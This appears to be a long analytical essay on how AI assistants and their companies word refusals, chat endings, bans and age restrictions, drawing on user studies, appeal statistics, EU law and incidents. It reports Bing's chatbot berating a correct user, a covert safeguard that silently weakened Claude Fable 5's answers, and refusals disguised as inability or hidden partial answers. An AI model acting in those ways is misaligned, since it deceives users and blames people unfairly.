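The share of correct flags matters for wording because a punitive notice blames everyone who receives it. Call that share q, and compare a punitive notice with a neutral one that announces the same restriction. Let B be the benefit of blaming a violator, for example through fewer later offences, and let C be the harm of blaming an innocent person, such as distress or a lost customer. On average, the punitive notice is better than the neutral one by

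q × B − (1 − q) × C

This is positive only when

q > C ÷ (B + C)

If blaming a violator does as much good as blaming an innocent person does harm, more than half of the flags have to be correct for blame to do more good than harm overall. If the harm is three times the benefit, more than 75% have to be correct. With the single detector above, the benefit would have to be more than five and a half times the harm. With two independent checks, blame would do more good than harm overall as long as the harm was less than about 32 times the benefit.

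The rule assumes that B is positive, which is doubtful. In the larger Alexa test, mild criticism did not change the rate of re-offending, and Sherman's defiance theory predicts that blame makes some offenders worse. If B is zero or negative, blame has no net benefit even when every flag is correct.

A company can also be justified in restricting people whom it would be wrong to blame. It might reasonably block requests that seem to be about growing a dangerous virus even if only 15% of its flags were correct, because stopping one real attacker could prevent enormous harm. The block itself provides that protection, and scolding the users who were flagged by mistake doesn't add to it.

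The share of correct flags also varies between detectors, so a company-wide figure isn't much use. A detector that finds a thousand accounts posting the same advertisement may be right nearly every time, while one that infers a user's intentions from a single question will be wrong far more often.

### How users experience a misreading

Interviews give some idea of what C consists of. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied chatbot refusals in conversations where people sought mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals, such as therapists and psychiatrists, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

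One user felt shame when a chatbot told her she was "bringing up something inappropriate", and said that many people experience such refusals as blame. Another user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He stopped feeling that the chatbot was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it.

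That reply contains no criticism, yet it made him feel watched. A notice with the detail that deterrence theory favours could therefore unsettle somebody who has been confiding in the assistant and has broken no rule, because it shows how closely the system reads what they write.

The users preferred refusals that cited the system's limits over ones that implied they had done something wrong. One praised the companion app Replika for replying "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." Another suggested that the AI could admit it makes mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt the user. Whether such wording is honest depends on why the system refused, but when most flags are wrong, it is accurate to say "our check may have misread your message."

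The user who described shame nevertheless came to prefer what Tang and colleagues call hard refusals, plain system messages such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." She could recognise them, so she knew something she had typed had set off a check. Soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, seemed to her like camouflage. She thought they might feel gentler to newcomers but over time spoiled the voice she relied on for support.

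Her experience suggests that the vague answers that did well in Zheng's experiment may do worse with people who use the same assistant every day. These users will probably learn to spot the pattern, and may then start to doubt the assistant's ordinary answers too.

Two users wanted the chatbot to check its understanding before refusing. One suggested a question like "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" An honest user could answer in a sentence, which would give the system new information for a second check. Users could also lie, so the question is a better safeguard for remarks about alcohol than for requests about explosives. It differs from the "why" question that did so badly on Alexa because it invites users to correct the system rather than to justify an insult.

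The professionals rated the effects of example refusals more favourably than users did, averaging 4.07 compared with 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. They generally supported referring people to human care, but one warned that someone already hopeless could conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. The interviews rely on people's own accounts, so they don't prove that users who felt misread had been misread.

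The sample was also small and self-selected. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support, all the participants lived in the United States, and Tang and colleagues drew their example refusals largely from news stories and Reddit threads, where people mostly post bad experiences. The interviews are good evidence that a refusal can make users feel ashamed or watched, but they don't show how often this happens. The preference for hard refusals may have come from only one person.

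### Mistaken suspensions

In November 2026, Google disabled the account of a developer named Noah. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the notice said someone appeared to have created or used the account with several others to violate Google's policies, and that a bot might be responsible. Noah later explained that he had set off Google's fraud detection by starting a trial after leaving the account inactive for a long time. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and attributed it to its anti-hijacking systems.

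The notice was cautiously worded ("appeared", "may"), but it made a false accusation and gave Noah no hint of what had happened. He blamed Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, because he had been trying to use it. Thousands of developers then asked whether they could lose their email and photos for using Google's AI products. Google had to explain that users who misuse one of those products lose access only to that product, and only after a warning. A notice that mentioned the inactivity and the trial might have prevented most of this.

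A notice can also fail by giving too little explanation. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Anthropic cited policy violations but didn't specify which terms Belo had broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, Belo regained access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive. The vague accusation left Belo unable to respond, and one decision put more than 60 people under suspicion at once. Nothing in these reports suggests that the notice was rude.

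Belo's chief technology officer and Noah each posted about their case on X, and both posts spread widely. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI accounts, points out that public pressure can make a company reconsider a ban, while ordinary users can only submit a form. The cases that reach the news are therefore not representative of mistaken bans, and probably include the ones that companies fix fastest.

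OpenAI has also suspended users by mistake. It wrote on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", and said it was restoring access and sorting out the effects on subscriptions and credits. This is about as clear as system-fault wording gets, since users learn outright that the suspension was wrong, but a company can only write it once it knows about the error.

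### Adults in teen mode

ChatGPT's age checks can restrict an account without accusing the user of anything. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use the service. OpenAI admits that this prediction is "not perfect". If the estimate is under 18, the system can switch the account to a version with teenage protections. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

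Some adults were furious anyway. To leave teen mode, they may have to send a selfie or an official ID to Persona, an outside company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a user who would rather cancel their subscription. Others resented having to give up personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. Softer wording wouldn't do much for these users, because they are annoyed at having to prove that the system got it wrong. That requirement is part of how severe the restriction is.

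The Decoder reports that the system also misclassified roughly 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million young people. OpenAI could catch more of them by having the detector flag users as minors on weaker evidence, but that would also move more adults into teen mode.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses. The table begins with the figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from the published totals.

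| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | Anthropic |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% | Anthropic |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | Anthropic; No AI Lockout for appeals and reversals |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | Anthropic |

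The 11% in the last row covers only bans that were appealed, about 3.5% of the total. If every banned user who didn't appeal was guilty, and Anthropic reviewed the appeals correctly, about 0.4% of all bans were mistaken. The published totals are also compatible with about 1.2 million mistaken bans, which is the figure if users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did.

The true rate of mistaken flags is probably in between. A spammer who has lost a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal a thousand times, so innocent people should be more common among those who appeal than among everyone flagged. But some innocent people miss the notice or give up, and others may be afraid to complain. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* warns that misusing the complaints process, for instance by submitting clearly unfounded notices, may itself lead to action.

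Reviewers can also mistakenly restore a violator's account or reject an innocent person's appeal, especially if they see only the evidence that caused the detector's error. Even a correct ban doesn't always involve misconduct. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Someone banned for this reason may have harmed no one, in which case a notice that implies abuse would be false even though the ban follows the rules.

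The rise from 3% to 11% is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, so a new or stricter detector may have made more mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers may also have become more careful or more lenient.

Among social networks and online shops, reversal rates vary widely by service. Platforms in the European Union have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions it reconsidered and the clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5%, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. SHEIN's rate probably overstates how often its moderators are wrong. A shop might, for example, remove a listing because a document is missing and restore it once the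 seller sends the document, which counts as a reversal even though the removal was right.

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate that European law provides. That may be true, but it's still far from an error rate. Even rulings by outside bodies can mislead. EU rules let users take a dispute to an independent settlement body, and these bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided in the same six months. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that many of its decisions are defaults, in which the user won automatically because the platform never sent the disputed content. A default doesn't establish that the platform's original decision was wrong.

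A company could find its real error rate by having people review a random sample of all its bans, including those nobody appealed, without telling them what the detector had concluded. The review would also give the company the value of q it needs to choose its wording.

### The legal duty to give reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services, and Article 17 sets out what some of them must tell users when they impose a restriction. It applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the notice must cover:

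- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts;
- the facts behind the decision;
- any use of automated systems in finding the content or making the decision;
- the law or rule involved, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and give users enough information to challenge the decision properly. Of the four messages about the spreadsheet user's closed chat, the bare one would clearly fall short, and so would the punitive one, because "you have been abusive" gives no facts. The neutral message with a reason comes closest, but it would also have to mention the automated check and explain how to complain. Article 17 lists no requirement about tone, so a company could include everything on the list and still insult the user.

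The duty applies only when the company acts because information from the user was illegal or broke the company's terms. It probably doesn't cover an adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager, since OpenAI isn't objecting to anything that person wrote. The restrictions it lists include suspending an account, or suspending the service "in whole or in part". Closing one chat might count as a partial suspension, but declining a single request probably doesn't.

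Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one, because people expect it to keep their prompts so that they can return to old conversations. Hacker and colleagues argued the opposite in 2023, reasoning that the model produces the text and the user only asks for it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's answers but not for the prompts, which users provide themselves. Their argument fits account bans well, because a company usually bans people for what they typed.

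The right to complain is narrower. Article 20 requires online platforms, defined as hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, to handle complaints from users. Private prompts don't meet that definition, but according to Lorente and Gardhouse, Custom GPTs usually do. These are versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish.

Article 20 also forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, because a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent settlement body. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but the platform has to engage with it in good faith, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

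On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI assistant in that category. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The rules mainly concern the service as a whole. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* lists the core requirements as risk assessments, independent audits, more transparency and access to data for researchers. None of these requires OpenAI to give a suspended user a reason or a hearing, so the designation does not change the argument about hosting and platforms.

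OpenAI and Anthropic already accept part of the law. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the ordinary ChatGPT interface among the services it covers and says that users may challenge certain decisions under Article 20. (It also counts warnings as suspensions, so its totals aren't comparable with Anthropic's bans.) Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered. A European user suspended over their prompts therefore has a good argument that they are owed a reason, but their right to have a complaint heard is less certain. OpenAI's general policy says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons, which is less than Article 17 requires.

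### Do detailed reasons help evaders?

Companies have a reasonable argument for vague notices because violators read them too. A user who learns that a chemical's name triggered a block can describe the chemical another way, and a fraudster who learns which of 200 messages gave them away will write the next 200 differently. The DSA partly allows for this. It exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (roughly, spam) and requires only as much precision as the circumstances reasonably allow.

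The usual reply is that a notice can name the rule and the conduct without revealing how the system detected it. It could read, "We suspended this account because messages sent on 3 and 4 March asked for help getting into other people's email. Our rules don't allow that. An automated system found the messages, and it can make mistakes. You can ask a person to review the decision." A security trainer who had been writing an exercise about stolen passwords would know what to explain. A thief would learn the dates and the rule, but not which phrases the system looks for or how many trigger a suspension.

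OpenAI's page on age prediction similarly gives examples of the signals but not how much each one counts. A teenager who reads it could still try to pass as an adult by avoiding certain topics or using ChatGPT at different hours, though they would be guessing at how much it helped.

Anthropic initially hid one of its limits on Claude Fable 5 completely. Hiding a restriction gives evaders the least information, but a wrongly flagged user gets worse answers and doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Anthropic later made the restriction visible and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

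Secrecy achieves less when people can easily experiment. Someone whose request the assistant refuses can reword it and try again in seconds. Even a bare refusal gives them feedback, so withholding the reason may only slow them down a little. When the company suspends accounts instead, each failed experiment uses up an account, and possibly a phone number or a payment card as well. Details of the detection method therefore help an evader more, and the company has a stronger reason to withhold them.

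What a person has to do to evade a rule also matters. If the spreadsheet user learns that twelve insults close a chat and stops at eleven next time, the notice has still reduced the abuse a little. But someone who finds another way to ask for weapon instructions gets the same instructions. Companies can therefore be precise when they explain restrictions for abusing the assistant. For dangerous requests, they could name the rule and the message but leave out what triggered the check, and have a human reviewer who can see the trigger handle the appeal.

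## What companies' products and rules say

Companies seldom publish experiments on their own notices, but public records show what their products told users and how some users reacted. None of these records isolates the effect of wording, because the companies nearly always changed the restriction or the model when they changed the wording.

### Bing and the bad user

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers on 7 February 2023. Within a week, one of them asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because the year was 2022. When the tester pointed out that it was 2023, the chatbot called the tester wrong, confused and rude. It wrote "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing", with a smiling emoji. It said the tester could admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation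 with a better attitude.

This is about as punitive as a message can get, because it judges the person and makes an apology one of the conditions for continuing. The tester was also right about the year, so in terms of Goffman's cycle of repair, the chatbot had reversed the offender and the offended party. Screenshots spread on Twitter and "good Bing" became a running joke, which suggests that many onlookers, who weren't being scolded themselves, found a scolding from a search engine more absurd than hurtful.

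On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Around the same time, the chatbot began giving a stock reply whenever a conversation became difficult. It apologised, wrote "I prefer not to continue this conversation", and added that it was still learning and appreciated the user's patience. The user then had to start a new topic.

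Many regular users hated the new version. A February 2023 Ars Technica report by Benj Edwards used the word "lobotomized" in its headline and described Reddit users who mourned the old chatbot or threatened to go back to ChatGPT. Four days after imposing the limits, Microsoft raised them slightly, to six turns a conversation and 60 a day.

Most of the complaints were about the turn limits and the loss of the chatbot's personality, and would probably have come whatever Bing's stock line said. They are therefore little evidence that neutral wording like Bing's, which blames nobody, annoys people. But the line gave only a preference, so users couldn't tell whether they had been rude, had asked about something forbidden, or had set off a filter by accident. The similar Replika message that one of Tang's interviewees liked at least told the user that the topic was the problem.

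### Claude's ability to end a chat

Anthropic's August 2025 chat-ending feature also lets an assistant end a conversation, but only as a last resort or when the user asks it to. *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’* (Jackson, 2025) lists examples of extreme cases, including requests for sexual material involving children and for information that would enable large-scale violence or terrorism. A controversial subject is not enough reason to end a chat. Anthropic instructs the model to stay with people at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, which puts safety above any interest the model may have in leaving.

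According to Storyboard18, users whose chat Claude has ended can start a new one, edit an earlier message, rate Claude's last message with a thumbs up or down, or send written feedback. The rating and feedback options give users a little of the voice recommended in procedural justice theory, but a thumbs down isn't an appeal and doesn't reopen the chat.

Anthropic said it added the feature mainly for model welfare, the idea that an AI system might have interests that deserve moral consideration. The company said it was highly uncertain whether AI systems have such interests. It had observed a "strong preference against" harmful requests in its models, and signs of "apparent distress" when users persisted with them. It considered letting the models leave an easy precaution.

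If the aim is to let the model leave a particular exchange, it makes sense that the user can open a new chat immediately. A company trying to deter abuse would be unlikely to allow that. The feature achieves this aim even if the user learns nothing from it, so a drop in repeat abuse would be welcome but isn't needed for the feature to succeed.

Outsiders know little about how often Claude ends conversations. A reporter for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to trigger the feature, but the model kept chatting. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, notes that Anthropic has published no figures on how often the feature ends a chat. Without those figures and a sample of the chats, outsiders can't estimate how many were ended by mistake.

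### The rule against cruelty

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic prohibited users from subjecting its models to "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty. The company says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that the rule is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It does not cover ordinary frustration and pushback, dark themes in creative writing, or the testing of models for research.

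The user's purpose therefore matters more than their language. A novelist can write a torture scene with Claude, and a researcher can insult it five hundred times to test how it responds. The spreadsheet user who hurls a dozen insults after three crashes is very probably exempt as well, because that is a very common kind of frustration. A closing message on Claude that cited a rule against repeated insults would be false.

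Claude can end a chat even when the user hasn't broken a rule. The user may have asked it to, or a frustrated user might conceivably lead it to do so without meeting the policy's definition of cruelty. A single notice for all ended chats therefore shouldn't imply a violation. "Claude ended this chat" is true in every case, and a second sentence could describe any user conduct that led to it.

Other cases are harder to judge. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) includes a Reddit post about a "digital whip" that somebody built to make Claude work faster. The whipping is sustained and looks cruel, but it has a purpose and is obviously a joke. Some people may be rude because they think it gets better answers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar found that ChatGPT-4o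 got 84.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. An earlier study by Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite prompts often made answers worse. Whichever study is right, a user who swears in every prompt to get better answers has a purpose that Claude could easily miss.

Anthropic names no threshold, such as a number of messages. That leaves room for judgement, but users can't know in advance when expressing frustration will count as cruelty. The clause is the last item in a list of cruel and psychologically harmful conduct that includes promoting suicide, bullying people and glorifying animal cruelty. A notice that quoted only the section's heading would group the recipient with people who had done those things.

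Anthropic says ending chats will remain the primary way it enforces the rule on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming tool. The policy as a whole covers everyone who sends text to Anthropic's models, including people who use Claude inside another company's app. Anthropic hasn't explained how it would enforce the rule in those apps.

### How a rule about conduct became a ban on users

On the day of the announcement, the technology blogger Jane Manchun Wong wrote on X, "Anthropic may start banning people for bullying Claude." By the next afternoon, some headlines left out the "may." *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) describes the rule fairly in the article but not in the headline. The article lists the exemptions and explains that ending conversations remains the main tool. Other outlets' headlines described a ban on the conduct rather than on users, including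 CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* and Prada's (2026) *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*.

The word "ban" causes part of the trouble because it can mean prohibiting an act or expelling a person. "Anthropic bans cruelty" is correct in the first sense, but a reader who knows about account bans will easily take it in the second. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026) compared 13 headlines with the policy and rated five as supported and eight as stretched. The count is at best a rough guide, because the website is run by machine and Claude Opus 5, a model made by the company the headlines were about, did the rating.

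The headlines did have some basis. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observes that the clause doesn't mention banning users. But elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic reserves the right to suspend or terminate access for any suspected violation, including violations of this clause. Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, reports that the company had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. Cruelty to Claude now breaks the rules, and Claude will usually respond by ending the conversation, but Anthropic has not ruled out suspending users.

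Retellings also changed the reason for the rule. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), a summary submitted to the technology site Slashdot, says Anthropic acknowledges that there is no evidence Claude can suffer. But Kimmins quotes the company as saying it is "highly uncertain" about the moral status of Claude and similar models. The Slashdot version makes the rule seem much sillier to readers who believe it.

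International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reports a backlash over empathy, user control and whether anyone should treat software like a person. Most people who use Claude will never see a notice about cruelty, so they will hear about the rule only through news coverage. A company can therefore write neutral notices and still get a reputation for punishing people who are rude to a computer. The policy's phrase "abusive or cruel" probably added to the coverage, because it makes a better headline than "repeated insults".

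### Should a closing message mention the AI's distress?

Anthropic's stated reason for the feature is that the model might be harmed, and there is a case for including that reason in the message. Without it, users don't learn the real reason for the restriction, and people generally respond better to a refusal that comes with a reason. If the model might suffer, a message that mentions only "our rules" also leaves out the possible victim. Mentioning distress might even reduce abuse, if it made abusers feel the guilt that Chin and Yi hoped to see.

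Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have, gives some support to this side. Anthropic wants Claude to feel free to set boundaries openly in situations it finds distressing and in cases of insult or sustained abuse. If Claude has something like emotions, the company doesn't want it to mask them systematically. But it also expects Claude to hold back as a good professional would, and a professional who ends a meeting with an abusive client usually doesn't describe their feelings.

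The first argument against an AI telling a user "You hurt me" is that no one can confirm the distress. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20%, and that the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish estimated 15% in 2025. The model's figure is weak evidence, because training shapes a model's statements about itself. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. An AI that says "You hurt me" states as fact something that even people who take the possibility seriously consider unlikely.

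The effect on users could also be bad, and would vary by user. Someone who is cruel for fun would learn that their cruelty works. A lonely person who talks to the assistant every night may be distraught at having hurt it. A tester who pasted in abusive comments to try out a filter would be accused of hurting someone despite having insulted no one. A user who finds the whole idea ridiculous would argue about consciousness instead of thinking about the insults. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* shows the likely tone, with its mock horror at a chatbot typing "Ow".

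Much of the disagreement depends on who makes the claim. An assistant that reports pain is claiming more than anyone knows. A company can truthfully write, "We let Claude end chats like this one in case they are bad for it. We don't know whether they are." That statement gives the real reason and asks for no apology, but it's odd to read when you are already angry. It would fit better on a help page linked from the notice, where curious users would find it. The notice could describe only the user's conduct, which the user can check against the transcript. If a user asks Claude before the chat closes why it might leave, it should answer honestly and include the uncertainty.

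### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have written guidance on how a model should refuse, and they mostly agree.

| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| May the model assume bad motives? | Rejects replies that impute a bad motive the user didn't express | Treats assuming bad intent on thin evidence as a failure of over-caution |
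| May it lecture? | Rejects replies that sound "judgmental and preachy" | Treats unrequested moralising as the same kind of failure |
| Must it explain a refusal? | Briefly, though a plain refusal is enough if the user stated an illicit purpose | No, but it must make clear that it is declining |

Neither company gives condemnation the role that Feinberg gave it. In an example from Anthropic, Claude should help someone who asks how to reset a bank password, but not if the person adds that the account is their grandmother's and they want to steal from it. Claude doesn't need to reprimand the person for the refusal to be effective.

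Companies' rules differ most on whether the system should give reasons. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which may withhold its reasons but may not hide that it is objecting. Claude must always tell users what it won't help with so they can look elsewhere. A refusal without an explanation meets this minimum. Wester's and Zheng's experiments suggest that users want more, and that a model that withholds its reasons will often annoy people without protecting anyone.

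OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec made it harder for outsiders to check refusals against the company's own standard. The revision removed much of the detailed style guidance and relies more on five broad values, on the view that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover. Previously, anyone could compare a real refusal with a rejected example, such as "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that", and see that it failed the standard. Judging a refusal against a value such as care is much harder. However, a long list of approved and rejected sentences becomes clumsy, and a model that imitates the approved ones may sound like a form letter. Tests are needed to show how closely models follow such guidance in practice.

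This guidance covers only what the model writes. Classifier notices, warning emails and suspension letters come from other parts of the company, and neither document was written for them. A user could therefore receive a tactful refusal from the model and an accusatory email from the company.

### Blocked prompts and warnings

In 2023, when Microsoft's image generator in Bing blocked a prompt, it showed a system notice saying that it had automatically flagged the prompt because it "may conflict with our content policy". The notice invited users to report a mistake and warned that more policy violations might lead to automatic suspension.

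The first part is careful to attribute the decision to an automated system, and "may" leaves open that the system is wrong. But the warning about "more" violations implies that the user has already committed one. The notice also didn't identify the rule or the offending word, so someone rewording a harmless prompt wouldn't know what to change, and each attempt could count towards a suspension. Microsoft could avoid presuming a violation by writing "Repeated violations can lead to suspension" and, if true, adding "We don't count prompts that we flagged by mistake."

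Anthropic's current policy handles the same point better by stating that a block doesn't in itself indicate a violation. An older version described a warning as "requesting a change in your behavior". That phrase also presumes a violation, which is reasonable if the company has established one. But Anthropic was asking for something the user could still do, whereas Bing's chatbot asked the tester to confess.

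### False inability and disguised refusals

Neutral wording can be dishonest. "I don't have access to that information" is false if the model has the information but a rule forbids sharing it, and so is an invented network error. "I can't write explicit sexual content" is not a lie, because in ordinary English "can't" covers both a lack of ability and a lack of permission, as when a shop assistant says "I can't sell you that without ID".

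Pasch's data suggest that users forgive a refusal more readily when it is attributed to inability than to policy. If so, companies have a commercial reason to present policy refusals as technical limits, and a company that cared only about its ratings would present every refusal that way. Users would then wait for a fix or try again later, when they should appeal or go elsewhere. Wrongly flagged users would lose the most, because they would not know there was a decision to appeal. Those who found out would also have reason to doubt every true report of a technical problem.

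Bing's "still learning" was a borderline case. The phrase was true of the project, since Microsoft was still adjusting the product, but many users probably took it to mean, incorrectly, that the chatbot was learning from their conversation and might soon be able to continue it.

Disguised refusals are harder to detect, as the vague answers in Zheng's experiment showed. An AI system can give a partial answer honestly by disclosing what it left out, as in "Here is how these locks work in general. I've left out how to open one without a key." The disclosure would probably make the reply less popular. Anthropic treats hiding the omission as a form of dishonesty. Claude may help with part of a task, but it shouldn't hand over a weakened result while pretending it has done its best.

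### Claude Fable 5's hidden limit

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against requests "targeting frontier LLM development", which means work on building the most advanced language models. According to the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, the safeguard would "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user when it detected such requests. A blog post by goncalovelosa gives Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

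Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers found the passage and accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic gave way almost at once, telling Maxwell Zeff of WIRED: "We’re changing Fable 5’s safeguards for frontier LLM development to make them visible" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, people would now learn when the system rejected or downgraded a request. The hidden version had lasted barely two days (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China*), and the restriction itself stayed in place.

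Anthropic's disclosure of the safeguard in the system card was a partial defence. The public could learn that some answers would be worse than they looked, but users couldn't tell whether their own were affected. The small share of traffic is also a weaker defence than it seems. At 0.03%, the safeguard would weaken 3 answers in every 10,000. If another 500 were poor for ordinary reasons, such as a bug in the code Claude wrote, an engineer's poor answer would nearly always be an ordinary mistake. But the engineer couldn't rule out the safeguard, and might spend days hunting for an error that Anthropic had introduced on purpose. The secrecy harmed everyone who did this kind of work, including the many whose answers Anthropic never touched.

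The episode also exposed a gap between the rules for the model and the rules for the company. Five months earlier, Anthropic had told Claude not to pass off weakened work as its best. That instruction may not strictly cover a safeguard that the company adds around the model, but in both cases the user receives weakened work presented as Claude's best.

While the limit was hidden, users had no refusal message to resent. It might have looked like the gentlest restriction of all, judged by satisfaction ratings alone, until people found out. Once the limit was visible, people could object to it. Willison welcomed the change, then argued that Anthropic should stop refusing this category of request altogether.

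## Tests of how current models refuse and withdraw

Researchers have begun to check what models write when they turn someone down. One team insulted eight models during harmless tasks, and another sent harmful requests to 16 models. Their results seem at first to conflict. In the first study, one of Google's models never commented on the user's behaviour. In the second, a different Google model called the user's request wrong more often than any other model did.

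### Insults during a harmless task

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026 using five-turn conversations. The user began with a harmless request about coding, facts, planning or writing. Over the next four turns the user became frustrated, insulted the assistant, abused it personally and then kept up the abuse. The user followed a fixed script regardless of the model's replies. Each model had 48 conversations, half in English and half in Chinese.

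Three other AI models then labelled every reply by majority vote. The labels covered hard disengagement, soft withdrawal (here, any milder step back), statements that help was still available, any work on the task, and boundary-setting, which meant responding explicitly to how the user was treating the assistant. A reply could have several labels. For example, "I can help, but I will not engage with insults" sets a boundary and offers help.

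The table shows how many of each model's 48 final replies received each label.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Help still available | Work on the task | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
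| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 differed the most. Half of Gemini's final replies ended the exchange, typically with a short line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." None of the 48 mentioned the user's tone. Fable 5 never ended the exchange. It set a boundary 47 times and said each time that it could still help, but it did any work on the task in only seven replies.

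Gemini's line is neutral because it blames nobody, but the spreadsheet user would not learn from it why the assistant had stopped or how to get help again. The same user would probably learn both from Fable 5, but would still have a broken script.

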